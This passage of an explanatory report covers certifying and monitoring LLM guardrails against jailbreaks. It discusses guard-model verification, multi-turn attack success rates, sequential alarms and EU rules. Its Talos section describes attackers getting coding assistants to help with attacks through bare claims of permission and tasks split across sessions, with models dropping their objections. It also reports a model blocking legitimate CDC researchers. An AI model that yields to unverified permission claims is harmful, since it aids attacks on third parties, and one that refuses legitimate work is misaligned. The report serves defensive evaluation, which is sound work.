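For ten copies and a 95% defence rate, the bound requires α to be at least 89%. The paper calls this bound tight, but the exact binomial formula requires only about 70%. The value of α depends on the attack, so a developer can't know it for an untried attack. The theorem therefore shows how well voting works if the model usually refuses the rewritten prompts, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse them.

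CluCERT, by Wang and colleagues, is closer to a conventional certificate. A language model first reduces the text to its most important words. The software then makes copies with random words replaced by synonyms, discards those whose meaning seems to have changed, and takes a vote across the rest. The certificate still counts changed words, but in the shortened text. An attacker edits the original text, where a single change might alter which words the language model keeps.

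A developer can also certify a fixed set of edits instead of all paraphrases. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) does this for embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The developer specifies edits that should preserve the meaning, such as synonyms and changes from active to passive voice, and edits that should change it, such as negation. The certificate checks that every edit in the first group moves the embedding less than any edit in the second.

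The bookshop could similarly generate 500 rewordings of a request and check its guard model on all of them. Because this check covers the whole list, it has no sampling error. It also treats "don't tell me the ending" correctly, since the shop can leave that message off the list. But the guarantee covers only those 500 rewordings, and an attacker can write another. The paraphrase training by Pinneri and Louizos may help with wordings outside the list, but it provides no certificate.

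### Verifying regions inside a guard model

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) avoid counting edits by working with a classifier's internal numbers. Before scoring a text, the classifier turns it into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. Texts with similar meanings tend to have nearby points. The final layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

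The researchers collected the points for 10,000 harmful texts, drew a box around them, and looked for the lowest score in the box. A higher total always gives a higher score, so the point with the lowest total also has the lowest score. To find it, they took each number's lower limit if its weight was positive and its upper limit if its weight was negative. If that point scores above the threshold, the final layer is certain to flag every point in the box.

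Suppose each text is represented by just two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1 and no constant. One harmful text is at (1, 0) and another is at (3, 4). Both have a total of 2, which gives a score of 0.88. The smallest box around them also contains the point (1, 4), which has a total of −2 and a score of 0.12. At a threshold of 0.5, the box fails because of that point, even though the classifier catches both texts.

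Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to detect toxic text. They tried one box for each classifier, then several smaller boxes around clusters of points. Every configuration contained a point that the classifier would miss.

Such a point can't be turned back into text, so the result alone doesn't show that a harmful prompt would get through. The researchers therefore checked the texts used to build the boxes and found that some already scored below the thresholds, so the misses are real. The lowest scores were 0.070, 0.002 and 0.003, compared with main thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. But a single box around all the points has to include the points for these texts, so the single-box test was bound to fail, and scoring the 10,000 texts would have revealed the same weakness.

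A missed point may also belong to a harmless text. In an earlier check of the method, at least 44 of 100 harmless test texts fell inside the single box for GPT-2. A classifier that correctly passes any of those texts fails the test.

The researchers' other approach replaces the boxes with overlapping bell-shaped distributions fitted to the harmful points. They calculate coverage, the share of the combined distribution that scores above the threshold. The table compares coverage with the classifiers' results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. The researchers used the same texts to choose the thresholds, and the lower threshold is the highest that catches all 100 harmful texts.

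| Classifier | Harmful texts caught | Coverage | Coverage at lower threshold | Harmless texts blocked at lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% | 3% |
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% | 59% |

The two thresholds are the same for Llama. Llama was clearly the best classifier on the test texts but had lower coverage than GPT-2. BERT and GPT-2 caught almost the same share of the harmful texts, but their coverage differed by 35 percentage points. Coverage therefore depends heavily on how well the clouds fit the harmful points, and it shouldn't be read as one minus the bypass rate. BERT reached 100% coverage only at a threshold that blocked 59 of the 100 harmless texts.

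The method verifies only the final layer. The earlier layers map each text to a point, and the certificate does not guarantee that a reworded request will map to a point inside the verified region.

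## Evidence from systems in use and monitoring after certification

The certificates described so far apply to inputs that an evaluator chose. Records of real attacks can show whether those inputs resemble the ones guardrails receive in use, but they rarely contain enough information to calculate a bypass rate.

### What attackers typed

AI coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor save logs of users' prompts on the machines that run them. Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, collected many logs that attackers had carelessly left behind. Its *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) reports that most of the time, the user simply claimed to be allowed to do the work and the model complied, with no sophisticated encoding. Users often said that they owned the target system, or that the task was part of a security competition or a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Some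 split a job across several sessions, described it in neutral words, or saved a claim of permission for the tool to read each time.

The models sometimes objected. One repeatedly challenged a user who was building a tool to flood targets with traffic, but only after supplying a basic version. Another called a mass-mailing plan "phishing-adjacent", then dropped its objections when the user claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were his own former users. In one person's 64 sessions, the model refused to run an exploit without written authorisation, but at other times went ahead after the user claimed to own the site. When a model refused to help one attacker, the attacker switched to an "uncensored" model, which did the work.

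Claims of permission are harder to handle than misspellings. A server's owner and an intruder can send the same message, and a guard model that sees only the text gives both the same score, so no threshold can separate them. The operator needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as proof that the user controls the server.

Failures are also hard to count because Talos often couldn't tell whether a user was doing authorised security work or only claiming to. One set of logs appeared to come from a legitimate researcher, in which case the model was right to help.

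### Why the logs give no bypass rate

Talos concludes that guardrails "did not provide much protection". In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Talos researcher Nick Biasini advises companies, "Don't trust model guardrails." The logs show that simple claims worked for several people, but Talos doesn't report the total number of attempts, so the bypass rate can't be calculated. Fifty successes would be a 50% bypass rate in 100 attempts but 0.5% in 10,000.

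The logs aren't a random sample either. People who gave up after an immediate refusal may have left little to find, which would make guardrails look weaker than they are. Skilled attackers who cover their tracks may also be missing, which could make guardrails look stronger than they are.

Other reports from systems in use have the same problem. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons after a model upgrade, and that biology experts judged some of the answers "dangerously accurate". It also reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Guardrails in use therefore sometimes allow dangerous answers and sometimes block legitimate users, but the article doesn't establish how often.

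The attacks in the logs only partly resemble those in test suites. Of the eight types that Bassani and Sanchez tested, veiled wording resembles the neutral phrasing in the logs, and role-play resembles the personas that some attackers gave their tools. Ciphers and suffixes found by search were among the most effective attacks in that study, but Talos found nothing so elaborate. Attackers have little reason to use such methods while a plain claim of permission works, though they could adopt them later. None of the eight types is a claim of permission. A test that scores one message at a time also can't represent a job split across sessions, where each message may look harmless.

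### Attacks over several turns

Real attackers often keep trying after a refusal. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026), another Cisco team, tested such persistence under controlled conditions on 15 commercial models from five companies. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The models also faced 6,986 attacks over 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to earlier replies. The table shows attack success rates for seven of the models.

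| Model | Single prompts | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The tests measured the models themselves, without the system prompts and content filters that a finished chatbot may add. The 88% figure is the rate for one model in one setting, across many kinds of harm, although Constantin's headline puts it next to bioweapon queries.

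An attacker with several turns can start with the best single prompt, so extra turns shouldn't reduce the chance of eventually succeeding. Yet Amazon's three Nova models had much lower attack success rates in conversations than with single prompts, possibly because Conley and Chang count successes per attack, and conversations averaged nearly five attacks each. If all conversations were equally long, Nova 2 Lite's 7.9% could mean that anywhere from 8% to 38% of them included a success. The requests may also have differed between the two tests, so the extra turns may not fully explain the increases for other models.

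Conley and Chang warn that some prompts are deliberately difficult and that the results don't estimate how common successful attacks are in the real world. They also reused Cisco's success labels without rechecking them. The most informative comparison is between the two Grok settings, which faced the same evaluation. Turning reasoning on halved the success rate of attacks that ran over several turns, so a certificate for one setting would not be reliable evidence about the other.

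### An alarm that can revoke a certificate

Singh (2026) shows in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a certificate does not bound behaviour under inputs that change after testing ends. The remedy is to keep testing and revoke the certificate if the results are bad enough.

Suppose the bookshop has certified that its guard model's bypass rate is below 1%. Each day it sends the guard model some fresh requests for endings and records the verdicts. If it repeated a fixed-sample test every day, the chance of a false alarm would keep growing. A sequential test avoids this by keeping a running total of the evidence, which starts at zero. The shop compares the 1% rate it accepts with a 5% rate it wants to detect, and permits a 5% chance of a false alarm. Using natural logarithms:

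- Each bypass adds ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.61, because a bypass is five times as likely at the higher rate.
- Each clean trial subtracts ln(0.99/0.95) = 0.041, because a clean trial is slightly less likely at the higher rate.
- The alarm sounds when the total reaches ln(1/0.05) = 3.0.

Two bypasses together add 3.22, which triggers the alarm if there have been at most five clean trials. Three bypasses trigger it with up to 44 clean trials, and four with up to 83.

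### What the alarm guarantees

If the chance of a bypass never exceeds 1% on any trial, the alarm has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding, however long the shop continues testing. To see why, undo the logarithms. The evidence then starts at 1, each bypass multiplies it by 5, each clean trial multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, and the alarm sounds at 20. At a bypass rate of exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

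0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1

The evidence therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets. Since the gambler's average wealth stays at £1, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20, a result called Ville's inequality. If the bypass rate is below 1%, the bets are unfavourable and a false alarm is even less likely.

The guarantee can hold even if the shop's testers learn from previous verdicts. The trials don't have to be independent, as long as the chance of a bypass on each one stays at or below 1%, whatever happened in earlier trials.

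### How tighter limits raise the number of trials

The 5% limit on false alarms doesn't determine how quickly the alarm detects a real problem. At a true bypass rate of 5%, the total rises by an average of 0.041 per trial, so it takes at least 73 trials on average to reach the threshold of 3.0. The average could be as high as 112, because the final bypass may carry the total well past the threshold. The table gives the corresponding range for stricter alarms.

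| Accepted rate | Rate to detect | Average trials until the alarm, at the rate to detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 73 to 112 |
| 1% | 2% | 765 to 943 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 739 to 1,136 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 7,745 to 9,537 |

Telling a reference bypass rate from a higher one takes about ten times as many trials when both rates are ten times smaller, because bypasses are ten times rarer. For tests that certify a system, Singh gives a minimum average sample size that roughly quadruples when the gap between the two rates is halved. With a reference rate of 45%, ruling out a rate one percentage point higher takes about 23,000 trials.

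Reducing the chance of a false alarm takes fewer extra trials. If the shop permits a 1% chance instead of 5%, the threshold rises to 4.6, and the average number of trials needed to detect a 5% bypass rate rises to between 112 and 151.

### Small increases and long clean records

An alarm designed to detect a 5% bypass rate can miss a smaller increase. At a rate of 2.5%, there are on average 39 clean trials for every bypass, and together they lower the alarm's running total by almost exactly as much as the bypass raises it. Below that rate, the total tends to fall. If the true rate is 2%, twice what the shop accepts, the alarm has at most a 45% chance of ever sounding.

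Singh solves this by comparing the accepted rate with many higher rates, spread evenly up to 100%, and averaging the evidence for them. An average of fair bets is still a fair bet, so the limit on false alarms stays the same. The table shows how many bypasses would set off each alarm after a given number of trials, if that alarm hadn't already sounded.

| Trials so far | Alarm for 5% only | Averaged alarm |
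|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 27 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 252 | 145 |

The averaged alarm is slightly slower at first, but after 10,000 trials it can detect a rate of 1.45%, while the simpler alarm can detect only rates of about 2.5% or higher.

Singh tested both kinds of alarm on simulated agents, in 48 matched runs of 24 tasks each. The attacker knew the alarm's rule and could see the current evidence. Without an alarm, there were 12.0 security violations per run. The averaged alarm reduced this to 3.8, and an alarm for a single rate to 4.7. Neither sounded in 48 runs without an attack. Much of the reduction came from stopping work, because the averaged alarm cut tasks per run from 24 to 12.2. Violations per task fell less, from 50% to 31%.

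Both alarms also react slowly after a long run of clean trials. After 1,000 clean trials, the simpler alarm's total is −41. If attackers then find a method that raises the bypass rate to 5%, the alarm takes, on average, over 1,000 more trials to sound.

A method that Page published in 1954 resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, so old successes can't hide new failures. But resetting removes the alarm's lifetime limit on false alarms. A threshold of 3.0 guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 trials. A threshold of 9.2 raises that minimum to 10,000 trials, and the alarm still detects a jump to 5% within 262 trials on average.

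### Expiry and renewal

The bookshop could instead give each certificate an expiry date and reset the alarm to zero with each new one. A clean record then counts only until the certificate expires. Each certificate has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm over 12 monthly certificates could reach about 46%.

A silent alarm isn't enough to renew a certificate, because the alarm also stays silent when there have been too few trials. The shop can run another fixed-sample test, or it can reverse the sequential comparison so that clean trials count toward renewal and bypasses count against it. The reversed comparison takes 73 clean trials in a row to rule out a 5% bypass rate, compared with 59 in a fixed-sample test, but it lets the shop check the results at any time.

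Revocation also has to change how the system operates. The shop could make the guard model stricter or turn off the assistant until a new version passes. Singh's guarantees assume that operation stops permanently when the alarm sounds and that the recorded outcomes are correct. The alarm can't prevent harm that happens before it sounds, so it is a poor substitute for other safeguards when a single bypass could be catastrophic.

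The alarm also covers only the kinds of request the shop tests. If customers start getting the ending by claiming to be the novel's editor, and the shop tests only misspelled requests, the alarm won't go off. The shop therefore needs to review some real conversations and add any new kinds of request to its tests. Because the mix of requests affects the bypass rate, the shop should also record each change to the tests and track the rate for new kinds separately.

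### What rules and developers require

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (European Commission, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025) applies to developers of models that pose "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. It requires safety mitigations to be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking, and recognises the importance of continuously assessing whether they work. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

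The code sets no numerical limit on the bypass rate. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had already said not to expect key performance indicators in the final version. Instead, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains, companies must set acceptable levels of risk in advance and keep risks below them. This lets a developer adapt its limits to the model, but two developers can follow the code and still have very different bypass rates.

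A single number in the code wouldn't make them comparable unless regulators also specified the source of the requests, the number of attempts and the way evaluators judge the outcomes.

Singh points to other rules that apply after release. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them once they are on the market, and NIST's risk management framework covers incident response and taking systems out of use.

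Anthropic has taken some steps voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and independent evaluators working inside AI companies. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei also wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. These thresholds would be based on a model's capabilities rather than its guardrail failure rate.

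Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as keeping safety and security measures up with development. As reported, the filters do not have to meet a numerical bypass limit before releases resume. Anthropic has separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend that delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which leaves the decision to the company's judgement.
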